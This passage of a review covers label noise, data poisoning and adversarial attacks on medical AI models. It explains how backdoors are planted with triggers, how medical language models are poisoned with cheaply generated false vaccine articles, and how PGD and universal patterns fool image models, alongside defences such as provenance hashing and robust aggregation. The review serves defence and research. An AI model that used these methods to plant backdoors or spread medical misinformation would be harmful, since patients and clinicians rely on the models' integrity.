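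Co-teaching requires a rough estimate of the share of wrong labels, which determines how many cases to drop. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) shows that picking low-loss cases works under diagonal dominance, which roughly means that cases in each class get the right label more often than any particular wrong one.

Expert relabelling uses a model only to decide which labels a person should check first. Bernhardt and colleagues give each case a score equal to the loss on its current label minus the model's uncertainty (entropy). If a patient is labelled healthy but the model gives a 95% chance of illness, the loss is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.2, so the score is 2.8. If the model gives a 50% chance, both numbers are 0.69 and the score is zero. Experts therefore start with labels that the model confidently contradicts and leave ambiguous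 cases for later, because those would take many votes to settle. Each selected case goes to one expert after another until one label has a majority.

*Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* uses a simpler method. Its labels described whole videos of operations and became less accurate when the researchers copied them onto individual frames. The researchers selected the 24,997 frames on which their models had the largest errors and corrected those frames' labels by hand.

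Relabelling makes fewer assumptions about the noise than the other methods, but it assumes that the majority of experts is right. It can also miss errors that follow a consistent pattern, because the model may have learned the pattern and therefore not flag them.

### Results on medical data

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing ten methods on seven sets of medical images. The researchers added label errors to four of the sets. For the case-dependent errors, a trained model picked plausible wrong diagnoses. The other three sets had real errors. DRTiD contains retinal photographs that community health workers graded for diabetic damage and experts later regraded. Kaggle DR+ also contains retinal photographs, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays with labels mined from reports.

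The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly, averaged over the last five passes through the training data. VolMinNet extends loss correction by estimating the matrix during training. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss term, with the label and the prediction swapped, so that the model memorises wrong labels more slowly.

| Images | Label errors | Ordinary training | VolMinNet | Co-teaching | Symmetric cross-entropy |
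|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue (PathMNIST) | Simulated, case-dependent, 50% | 56.5 | 54.0 | 86.5 | 56.2 |
| Skin (DermaMNIST) | Simulated, case-dependent, 20% | 80.0 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 77.4 |
| Retina (DRTiD) | Real | 46.4 | 47.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 |
| Retina (Kaggle DR+) | Real | 65.6 | 54.2 | 62.4 | 65.9 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert) | Real | 37.1 | 28.6 | 35.3 | 40.5 |

Co-teaching raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on bowel tissue with simulated label errors but lowered it on all three datasets with real errors. Across those three datasets, the ten methods did worse than ordinary training in 22 of 30 comparisons. Only symmetric cross-entropy and CDR, which limits how much the parameters that seem to be memorising errors can change, did better than ordinary training on all three.

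Even the largest of these gains may come mostly from comparison with a poor baseline. In ordinary training, the network becomes less accurate as it starts to memorise wrong labels, and developers can avoid some of that loss by stopping early. Ma and colleagues also report accuracy at the point where each model did best on a separate set of noisy labels. By that measure, ordinary training scored 59.4% on DRTiD, ahead of all ten methods, and symmetric cross-entropy scored 55.1%. On CheXpert, six of the ten methods still beat ordinary training. A hospital should probably try stopping early before anything more complicated.

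Confident learning did badly at finding real label errors in a set of skin photographs. Gröger and colleagues collected votes from medically screened crowd workers on a public set of 16,577 photographs with 114 diagnoses, and judged 32% of the labels clearly wrong. Confident learning ranked the labels by suspicion no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The best method, SelfClean, came from Gröger's own research group and reached only 0.58. Among the 100 labels that each method ranked most suspicious, at most 35 were wrong, when picking at random would have found about 32. The crowd's judgments were an uncertain reference, since they matched the dermatologists' on only 67% of the labels that both checked. Errors in the reference would make any method look worse, but probably not enough to make a good method score this low.

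Expert relabelling has produced better results, though they were partly simulated. Bernhardt and colleagues used the NIH X-rays, where most of the label errors were real and some were added, and simulated the experts' answers from the confidence that the competition's radiologists had recorded. Checking images in the order ranked by an ordinary model took a third as many readings to get 90% of the labels right as checking them at random. They did not report how much the corrected labels improved a chest X-ray model.

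For patient records, Yang and colleagues tested a method that pushes a model to give similar outputs for similar patients, regardless of their labels. They trained the model to recognise COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs at one English hospital trust, and tested it there and at three others. With no added label errors, the method was not significantly better than ordinary training. When they flipped 40% of the positive labels and 0.5% of the negative ones, it raised AUROC by up to 0.037 over ordinary training, from 0.805 to 0.842 on one test set. These flips were random within each class, so they lacked the patterns that make real errors hard to correct.

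Most of this work concerns labels for a whole image or patient, but *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for choosing label-noise methods when several sites jointly train a model that outlines structures in scans.

### When rare patients look like errors

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the patient is unusual. This ambiguity explains much of co-teaching's failure on medical images. The skin dataset has seven classes, one much larger than the rest. With 20% simulated label errors, Ma and colleagues found that co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images in the large class. In two of the small classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, so the network could not learn those classes and its accuracy on them was zero.

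The same thing seems to have happened with real label errors in DRTiD. Co-teaching did about as well as ordinary training on the three mildest grades of eye disease but failed completely on the two most severe, which are the most important to catch in screening.

To check that class size was the cause, Ma and colleagues took the bowel tissue images, whose classes are nearly equal in size, and removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. With 20% simulated errors, co-teaching had beaten ordinary training in every class of the original set. On the imbalanced set, it still raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 87.6% but did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes, which a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

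Methods that try to help neglected groups can make the opposite mistake and treat wrong labels as rare cases. Some of them give more weight to cases the model gets wrong, assuming that these belong to a minority, but the loss alone can't distinguish a rare case from a mislabelled one. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) shows, on non-medical data, that as label noise increases, such a method picks up more mislabelled majority cases, and accuracy for the worst-off group drops sharply.

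*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) offers a partial remedy by averaging each case's loss over several rounds of training before judging its label. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* proposes another, which is to select cases separately within each class. In the example with 1,000 patients, a developer would keep slightly under 64% of those labelled ill and slightly under 97.7% of those labelled healthy. This prevents cases in a small class from being discarded in favour of those in a large one, but it requires an error rate for each class, and unusual patients within a class are still discarded first.

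Ma and colleagues modified DISC, a method that also relabels some of the cases it rejects, by adding class-specific thresholds and changing the loss. Final accuracy on DRTiD rose from 45.2% to 57.2%, and the modified method beat ordinary training on all three real datasets. But they designed the changes after seeing how methods failed on the same datasets, and ordinary training with early stopping was still slightly better on DRTiD.

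Tjandra and Wiens use a small set of expert-checked charts to learn which patients tend to get wrong labels. A second network estimates the chance that each label is right, and the main model gives less weight to doubtful labels. Because this alone would reduce the influence of underdiagnosed groups, the method also raises each group's weight to compensate. If it estimates that 30% of a group's labels are wrong, it divides the group's weight by 0.7. They tested this on predicting respiratory failure in 15,873 intensive care stays, with simulated errors and checked labels for 2% of the training data, or about 250 stays. On a combined score for accuracy and equal performance across racial groups, it reached 0.84, against 0.81 for the next best method. In further tests, performance fell on some datasets when one group made up nearly all of the checked cases. A hospital that checks charts for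 this method therefore needs to include enough patients from the groups whose diagnoses it is most likely to have missed.

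## Guarding training data against deliberate corruption

Label-correction methods look for accidental errors, but in a poisoning attack someone corrupts the data deliberately and can make each altered case look ordinary. The attacker may plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. Other attacks use no trigger and target a single subject, for example by training a model to describe a safe vaccine as dangerous.

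### How a backdoor gets past testing

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and labelled the copies with a wrong digit of their choice. Then they added the copies to the training data and retrained the network. That corner is dark in every genuine image, so the network could fit all the data by classifying the digit normally when the pixel was dark and giving the attacker's answer when it was lit.

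The network's error rate on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on uncorrupted data, but it gave the answer the attacker had chosen for more than 99.9% of marked digits.

A radiology technician could try to plant a backdoor in a model by adding a small bright square to copies of training X-rays that show pneumonia and labelling the copies healthy. If the hospital then tested the model on 10,000 X-rays from its archive, none would have the square, so none would activate the backdoor and the measured accuracy would be normal. Testing on a million more wouldn't help, because the hospital would need images with the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

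Backdoors can also come from a model that someone else trained. Gu and colleagues put one in a network for American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network built from an original without the backdoor. Many medical image models are also built by retraining a public network.

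Attackers can corrupt a model using only correctly labeled examples, which an expert checking the labels would approve. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made language models judge almost any text positive if it mentioned James Bond. In one version of the attack, they looked for texts that mention Bond repeatedly and are positive, but that a model mistakes for negative. Training on these texts corrects the mistake partly by making the name itself count as positive.

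### False medical text in language models

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested what happens if someone plants false medical articles on the web and developers later collect them to train a language model. They used the Pile, a public collection of training text, and judged seven of its 22 parts open to planted text, including raw web pages and video subtitles. Most of the Pile's medical content comes from PubMed's collections of medical papers, which are harder to corrupt, but a significant share comes from web pages.

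The team got GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write the false articles by telling it the articles were for research against misinformation. The team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours, according to Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. An attacker could post such articles as ordinary web pages or as hidden text on a page.

The researchers then trained models from scratch with the false articles mixed in. At first, the articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens (words or parts of words) for models with 1.3 billion parameters. In later tests with vaccine misinformation, they cut the share to 0.001%. For a model with 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens, that meant a million tokens, or 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

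Reviewers read hundreds of passages the models wrote in response to prompts such as a vaccine's name followed by "risks". Even at a dose of 0.001%, harmful content rose by 4.8%. This almost certainly means percentage points, because reviewers couldn't reliably detect a relative rise that small in a few hundred passages. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, puts the share of harmful answers at this dose above 7%. It also reports that models given larger doses wrote more harmful text about medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

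The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks are mostly exam questions with a fixed set of answers, spread over all of medicine, so few questions would cover the targeted subjects. Models this small also probably scored close to chance on the harder exams, so their scores had little room to fall. The result shows that a normal score is poor evidence of clean data, but poisoning might lower a larger model's scores more.

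In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) adapted BioGPT, a biomedical language model, to 65,000 notes on breast cancer patients. They then poisoned it to insert wrong drug names, such as replacing the painkiller Tylenol with mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy. Standard scores for fluency and for similarity to a reference answer barely changed, so they gave little sign of the poisoning.

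Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned models by prompting them for safe, evidence-based answers, supplying relevant PubMed abstracts, and training a model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced harmful output. However, the researchers hadn't trained the models to follow instructions, so the first two methods might work better on a commercial chatbot.

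The team then tried to catch the model's harmful output, rather than repair the model, by using a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. GPT-4 breaks a passage into short statements, each linking two concepts. Software then matches the terms to the nearest ones in the graph, which holds 416,302 relationships extracted from medical papers, and counts a statement as false if it isn't there. For negative statements, the software reverses the answer, so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as true because the graph has no link from aspirin to treating that kind of stroke.

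Alber and colleagues report that the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, that 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, and that it classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless ones. Harmful passages should be much rarer in practice. If 7% were harmful, the check would flag about 590 of every 1,000 passages, and only 64 of those would be harmful.

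The graph may also lack true statements about a new drug or a rare disease, and the check would then count them as false. NYU Langone, where the team works, says the check runs in near-real time and is easy to deploy on consumer hardware, but the main version tested relied on GPT-4 for its first step.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that attackers can compromise health care AI with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset, and typically succeed at least 60% of the time. If that is right, collecting more data gives a hospital no protection. They combine findings from 41 earlier studies with eight hypothetical attacks, and are open about reporting no new experiments. But their main table lists laboratory results under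 headings such as "medical imaging" and "clinical decision support", which makes the evidence look more medical than it is.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that corrupting a language model takes about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of its training dataset. The team trained 72 models of different sizes. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, so that the models would learn to write gibberish after the phrase. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same number of poisoned documents worked on all of them.

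When discussing clinical decision support, Abtahi and colleagues cite *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), in which Rando and Tramèr corrupted the human ratings that teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The table compares the claim with these two studies and two others it rests on.

| Use and number of samples in Abtahi and colleagues' paper | Source they cite | What the source attacked | How much poison it used |
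|---|---|---|---|
| Any dataset size: 100–500 | Souly and colleagues | General language models | 250 documents worked; 100 did not |
| Clinical documentation and diagnosis: 250–500 | Wan and colleagues | Judgements of sentiment and toxicity | 20–400 examples, with about 5,000 training samples |
| Clinical decision support: 100–250 | Rando and Tramèr | A general chatbot's refusals | About 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 |
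| Radiology and pathology: 100–500 | Gu and colleagues | Handwritten digits and traffic signs | 10% of the training digits, or at least 6,000 |

None of these four studies used medical data. Rando and Tramèr found that 212 altered ratings corrupted the intermediate model that scores the chatbot's answers, which may be where the lower number comes from. But the finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The row on images cites the later journal version of *BadNets*, but the figures here are from the 2017 preprint. For vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, Abtahi and colleagues cite a paper presented in February 2018, more than two years before researchers introduced that design.

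The number of samples an attacker needs also depends on the goal. An invented trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, so extra clean text does little to weaken its effect, although further training on clean text did slowly weaken one backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. Abtahi and colleagues open their paper with a different attack, in which about 250 poisoned images in a million make a model miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Unlike the trigger phrase, those groups appear in the clean data. If 5,000 clean images show early cancer in the targeted group and the attacker adds 250 more labeled "healthy", about 95% of such images still have the right label, so the model should mostly learn the right answer. A clever choice of images might do more damage, but none of the four experiments shows that 250 would be enough.

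Alber and colleagues' attack also has no trigger, and they assumed that the amount of poison must grow with the dataset. They estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles instead of 2,000. So more data does dilute false medical facts, though 40,000 articles would still cost less than $100.

It is also unclear how often planted behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test this. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that three of their four attacks survived when 0.1% of the original data was poisoned. The simplest attack, which makes the model produce gibberish, survived at 0.001%.

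A hospital should assume that a few hundred poisoned samples might be enough for a simple backdoor, though the specific numbers for medical images remain unproved. It should not treat a dataset as safe because it is large. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents, hidden instructions in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

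### Auditing samples and recording their origin

Suppose a million training images include 250 poisoned ones, and staff check 1,000 images at random. Each image has a 99.975% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is 0.99975^1,000, or about 78%. The audit would therefore find at least one poisoned image only about 22% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require checking about 12,000 images. Both figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned image on sight, which is optimistic if the trigger is faint or the label is correct.

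Suppose that 50 hospitals contributed 20,000 images each, and that all 250 poisoned images came from one of them. Poisoned images would make up 1.25% of that hospital's contribution, so checking 1,000 of its images at random would almost certainly find some. But staff may not know which hospital to check. Checking 100 images from each of the 50 hospitals would find a poisoned one about 72% of the time, hardly better than checking 5,000 images chosen at random from the whole collection. Once a poisoned image or a complaint leads staff to suspect a particular hospital, they can check more of its images, and developers can retrain the model without its data.

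This only works if the developers have kept provenance records of where each item came from, who labelled it and any later changes. A good record also includes a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the kind Finlayson and colleagues proposed for images sent to insurers. The hash exposes later edits, but not a label that was deliberately wrong from the start. A technician who poisons images during ordinary work would leave an accurate record of having handled them, though that would at least help an investigation.

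Records are harder to keep for text from the web. Alber and colleagues' division of the Pile by the kind of site each text comes from is a crude substitute. They counted Wikipedia as protected because its editors police it, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes having medical experts read everything as impractical and prohibitively expensive.

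Model files need provenance records too. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a trained model's parameters, while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. An audit of the training data would not find such a change. A hospital could detect it by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published, but only if the change was made after the hash was published.

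### Removing outliers and detecting backdoors

Outlier removal works only if poisoned cases differ from clean ones in a way that a model picks up, even if a person can't see it. For medical images, Abtahi and colleagues recommend spectral signatures. In this method, developers first train a model on all the data and record the values in its last hidden layer for each training image. These values summarise what the model has extracted from the image. Within each diagnosis, developers find the direction in which the summaries vary most, remove the images farthest from the average in that direction, and train a new model on the rest. Poisoned images that share a trigger may lie together at one end of that direction.

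The method works best when a large share of the images is poisoned. Suppose the poisoned images make up a share s of the images labelled healthy and lie a distance d from the others. When s is small, they add about s × d² to the variance. To add as much variance as the largest ordinary differences between patients, they must lie just over three standard deviations away if s is 10%, and about 45 if there are 250 poisoned images among 500,000. At smaller distances, the direction of greatest variation will probably reflect something else, such as the make of the scanner, and the method will remove the wrong images.

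Outlier removal can also misclassify rare patients as poisoned data, much as co-teaching misclassified them as labelling errors. Wan and colleagues tested a similar filter on their poisoned text, discarding examples with a high loss. This removed many of the poisoned examples, but they rated the protection as moderate and found that it reduced accuracy on clean data. It therefore seems better to have an expert review flagged cases than to delete them automatically.

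Backdoor detection examines the trained model rather than the data. In their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. They found these neurons using images that contained the trigger, which a hospital would not have. A hospital could instead run clean images through the model and remove neurons that stay inactive. It could also search for the smallest mark that makes the model give a particular diagnosis whatever the image shows, and repeat the search for every diagnosis. If one diagnosis needs a much smaller mark than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

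Either method can mislead in medicine. A neuron that stays inactive on 5,000 typical patients may be the one that responds to a rare disease. A model trained on uncorrupted data may have learned to associate a marking from a portable X-ray machine with serious illness, because hospitals use those machines for patients too ill to move. The search for small marks would wrongly flag that model as attacked, though discovering the association would still be useful.

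Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several models from different vendors, or several versions of one model. If one model suddenly began to disagree with the others about a group of patients, staff would investigate. They would not need to know the backdoor's trigger, and an attacker would have to poison several models to escape notice. But even expert radiologists disagree on 3% to 5% of cases, so a backdoor that affects a handful of patients could easily go unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested the proposal in clinical use or worked out its cost.

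### When hospitals train a model together

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' data. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' data and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts another round. Nobody outside a hospital sees the data behind its update, and a dishonest hospital can send any numbers as its update.

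Suppose that nine hospitals propose to raise a parameter by 0.10 and the tenth proposes 0.90. The mean is 0.18, so the tenth hospital has nearly doubled the change. If that hospital had proposed 9.10, the mean would have been 1.00.

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits how much one participant can affect the result. The median, the middle value, is 0.10 in this example. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.10. The server applies either rule to each parameter separately.

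Krum instead selects one hospital's entire update. The server assumes at most f of the n hospitals are dishonest. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, then keeps the update with the smallest total. With ten hospitals and one assumed attacker, it counts the seven nearest. An update of 0.10 totals zero and the update of 0.90 totals 7 × 0.8², or 4.48, so Krum keeps one of the 0.10 updates. In a real round, where all the updates differ, the model would learn from only one hospital.

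All three rules assume that honest participants send similar updates. That is reasonable in a data centre, where each computer can work on a random share of the same data, but hospitals don't get random shares of patients. If the tenth hospital is a specialist cancer centre, its update of 0.90 may reflect tumours that the other nine rarely see, and the rules would discard it as they would an attack. The shared model would then work well for general hospitals but might fail patients with those rarer tumours.

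A careful attacker can also stay within the normal range. Suppose nine honest hospitals send evenly spaced values from 0.06 to 0.14, with a median of 0.10. If an attacker joins as a tenth hospital and sends 0.14, the median rises to 0.105. There is no good reason to reject 0.14, because an honest hospital sent the same value. The shift of 0.005 is small, but the attacker can push in the same direction in every round. Abtahi and colleagues cite research on such attacks and consider robust aggregation inadequate against them, though they still recommend it as the main defence for federated learning.

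They also warn that three to five compromised countries could act together in the European Health Data Space, which will connect health data across 27 countries. A median can in principle withstand five dishonest participants out of 27, but only if the honest countries send similar updates. Their patients and health systems differ at least as much as those of ten hospitals.

The server's operators could ask the hospital that sent an unusual update to explain it before deciding whether to discard it. They could also test the shared model with and without the update, using data from that hospital's patients and from patients elsewhere. If the update helps cancer patients and harms nobody, it probably isn't an attack. If it helps only at the hospital that sent it, that hospital could keep its own version of the model.

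### How privacy protections hinder audits

Some federated systems hide each hospital's update from the server, because an update can reveal information about patients. In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the numbers cancel out in the total. In the example with ten hospitals, the server receives only the total of 1.80, from which it can calculate the mean of 0.18. But it can't compute the median or detect that one hospital sent 0.90. Cryptographic methods can find the median of hidden values, but they require much more computation and communication.

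Training a medical model on patients' data can put their privacy at risk. Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular person's data had helped to train a model. According to a Chinese news report, *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险* (赵, 2026), they used seven large clinical datasets and identified the most vulnerable people almost without error. Patients with rare diseases and members of ethnic minorities were among the most exposed, and larger models leaked more. An outlier audit would flag many of the same patients, so auditors would most often want to open the records that most need protection.

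Privacy law makes some audits even harder, including those that could detect the hypothetical attack through staged appointments. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this attack would take 200 to 500 people and 12 to 18 months, and cost $20,000 to $200,000. Each visit looks normal, so a hospital could detect the pattern only by comparing many patients' records. The American privacy rule, HIPAA, allows such comparisons under certain conditions, but they report that most institutions avoid them for fear of breaking the rules. In Europe, the GDPR gives health data special protection and restricts automated decisions about people.

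The paper describes these as practical hurdles rather than absolute legal barriers, since both laws allow some processing for health care operations and security. It also estimates that poisoning would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months, or for years where privacy rules limit monitoring. These figures are expert judgement, because there are no documented attacks to measure.

Removing patients' identities before sharing data often removes dates and can break the links between a patient's scans. An auditor may then be unable to see that the same person appears twice with contradictory diagnoses, or that all the suspicious images come from one week. The hospital that supplied the data could keep the key that links each record to a patient. When an auditor queries a record, hospital staff would check the patient's chart and say only whether the diagnosis is right. The person who checks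 the chart should not be the person who supplied the data, since the supplier could be the attacker.

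## Measuring how easily an attack changes a diagnosis

To measure how vulnerable a model is to evasion attacks, researchers alter test cases within a fixed limit and count how many diagnoses change. The count depends on how well they search for alterations that change a diagnosis, so a poor search can make a vulnerable model look safe.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Suppose a model's loss is L(x, y) for an image x whose correct diagnosis is y. The attacker wants the change δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than the perturbation budget, ε. The L∞ norm of δ is the size of the largest single change. Some attacks instead limit the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value in a 224 × 224 pixel colour image changes by 0.01, the L∞ norm is 0.01 but the L2 norm is about 3.9.

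Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a large network, but for very small changes the loss is almost linear. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss for pixel i, the loss rises by about the sum of gᵢ × δᵢ. Each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker changes each one as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss, which gives δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ), where the sign is +1 or −1. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014.

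The slopes change as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. At each step, it recomputes the slopes, moves every pixel by a step size α, and returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, with values 0.50 and 0.20, and an attack can change each by at most 0.02. The loss has a slope of 1 for the first pixel, while the second pixel, v, contributes −200(v − 0.19)², which peaks at v = 0.19 and has a starting slope of −4. FGSM moves the pixels to 0.52 and 0.18. Based on the starting slopes, the loss should rise by 0.02 × (1 + 4), or 0.10. It rises by only 0.02, because the second pixel passes the peak and its contribution returns to its starting value. PGD with a step size of 0.01 first moves the pixels to 0.51 and 0.19. The second slope is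 now zero, so the next step moves only the first pixel, which reaches its limit of 0.52. The loss rises by 0.04 in total.

If the model had to choose between two diagnoses and gave the correct one a 51.5% probability before the attack, FGSM would reduce this to 50.5% and PGD to 49.5%, so only PGD would change the diagnosis. To force a particular wrong diagnosis, the attacker lowers the loss for that diagnosis instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

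### The first medical attacks

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked three image models using PGD with a budget of 0.02 and 20 steps, reducing each model's AUROC to 0.000. On average, the models were 100% confident in their wrong answers. When the researchers used images altered to fool a separately trained copy of each model, the original models correctly classified 0.01% of retinal photographs, 15.1% of chest X-rays and 37.9% of skin photographs.

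They also tried adversarial patches, visible squares that cover part of an image. They trained each patch on many images at random positions and angles, so an attacker could add the same patch to any image without further calculation. The transferred patches reduced all three AUROCs to 0.004 or less. As a control, they made patches from real images that the model had classified most confidently as the desired diagnosis.

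With the control patches, accuracy on chest X-rays was 92.1%, close to the original 94.9%, but AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, little better than chance. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this damage, because most of the test X-rays were presumably healthy and a model could score well by calling nearly all of them healthy.

### What makes an attack transfer

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier medical studies of transferred attacks trained the substitute and target networks on the same data. They tested how much this helps the attack by varying the training images, the network design and whether the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

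The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two network designs. The slides show lymph node tissue that may contain breast cancer.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pre-trained on ImageNet** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design, same images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
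| **Neither pre-trained** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pre-training made the retina model more accurate but much easier to attack through a substitute model. On slides, it did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred less well. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit most from pre-training also keep most of what they learned from it, so two such networks have more in common. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, describe a more general cause, which is that networks trained on the same task tend to pick up the same statistical patterns, including ones that predict the diagnosis but mean nothing to a person.

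A small private dataset doesn't protect a hospital that builds its model from a public pre-trained network. Bortsova and colleagues trained retina models on a tenth of the usual images and attacked them through a substitute model trained on other patients. When the target and substitute were both pre-trained, the attack reduced AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pre-training, AUROC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but the model was already too inaccurate to be useful.

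Bortsova and colleagues recommend disclosing less about a model's design and relying less on standard components, as long as performance doesn't suffer much. Giving up pre-training would lower the retina model's AUROC by 0.08 across all patients, which seems like a bad trade-off unless attacks are common.

They also question the claim in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical models are easier to attack than models of everyday photographs. That claim came from white-box tests. In their own black-box tests, the changes to the images became visible before the attacks became highly effective.

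### One pattern for every image

In a universal attack, the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, built such patterns from everyday photographs, without any medical images. The patterns changed about 80% of one model's diagnoses for skin photographs, about 50% for chest X-rays and 40% to 60% for cross-sectional scans of the retina. Random patterns of the same size changed far fewer diagnoses. The method still needs the model's gradients, but keeping patients' images private would not stop an attacker who has obtained the model.

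Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, removed that requirement too. A pathology foundation model is a large network, trained on many tissue images, that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Developers then train a small classifier on those features for each task. The team created a pattern that attacked the features of one such model, UNI2-h, and then tested it on models they had not used to make it.

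They started with a blank pattern and 900 small images of bowel tissue, 100 from each of nine types. At each step they added the pattern to five images and used PGD to make the resulting features as different as possible from those of the original images. No pixel could change by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. They hid a random half of the pattern at each step and ignored part of the network's gradient, so that the pattern wouldn't depend too closely on UNI2-h. The process took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and using 100,000 images instead of 900 made no significant difference.

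On new images, the pattern cut the accuracy of UNI2-h from 97.37% to 12.27%, about the same as guessing among nine types. It also cut the accuracy of two unseen models, Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. The pattern also worked on tissue images from other collections, and on one of these it lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

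Patterns optimised for a single image or tissue type were stronger on their targets but less effective on other images. When the team optimised a separate pattern for each image, UNI2-h misclassified every one of those images, but it still classified 95.00% of other images correctly when the same patterns were applied to them. A pattern made for one tissue type reduced accuracy on new images of that type to 29.80%. The universal pattern reduced accuracy more than either of these on images not used to make it.

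To check that the pattern's structure mattered, the team added random noise within the same limit of 20, and accuracy hardly changed. This control was imperfect because the noise values were spread evenly between −20 and 20, whereas many of the pattern's values were at the two extremes. If all of them had been, the noise would have had only a third of the pattern's energy (the average squared change). Bortsova and colleagues used a fairer control by shuffling the attack's own values among the pixels. On slides, AUROC was still 0.87 with shuffled noise at the largest budget they tried. That budget was less than half of 20, but random noise still seems very unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy to 12%.

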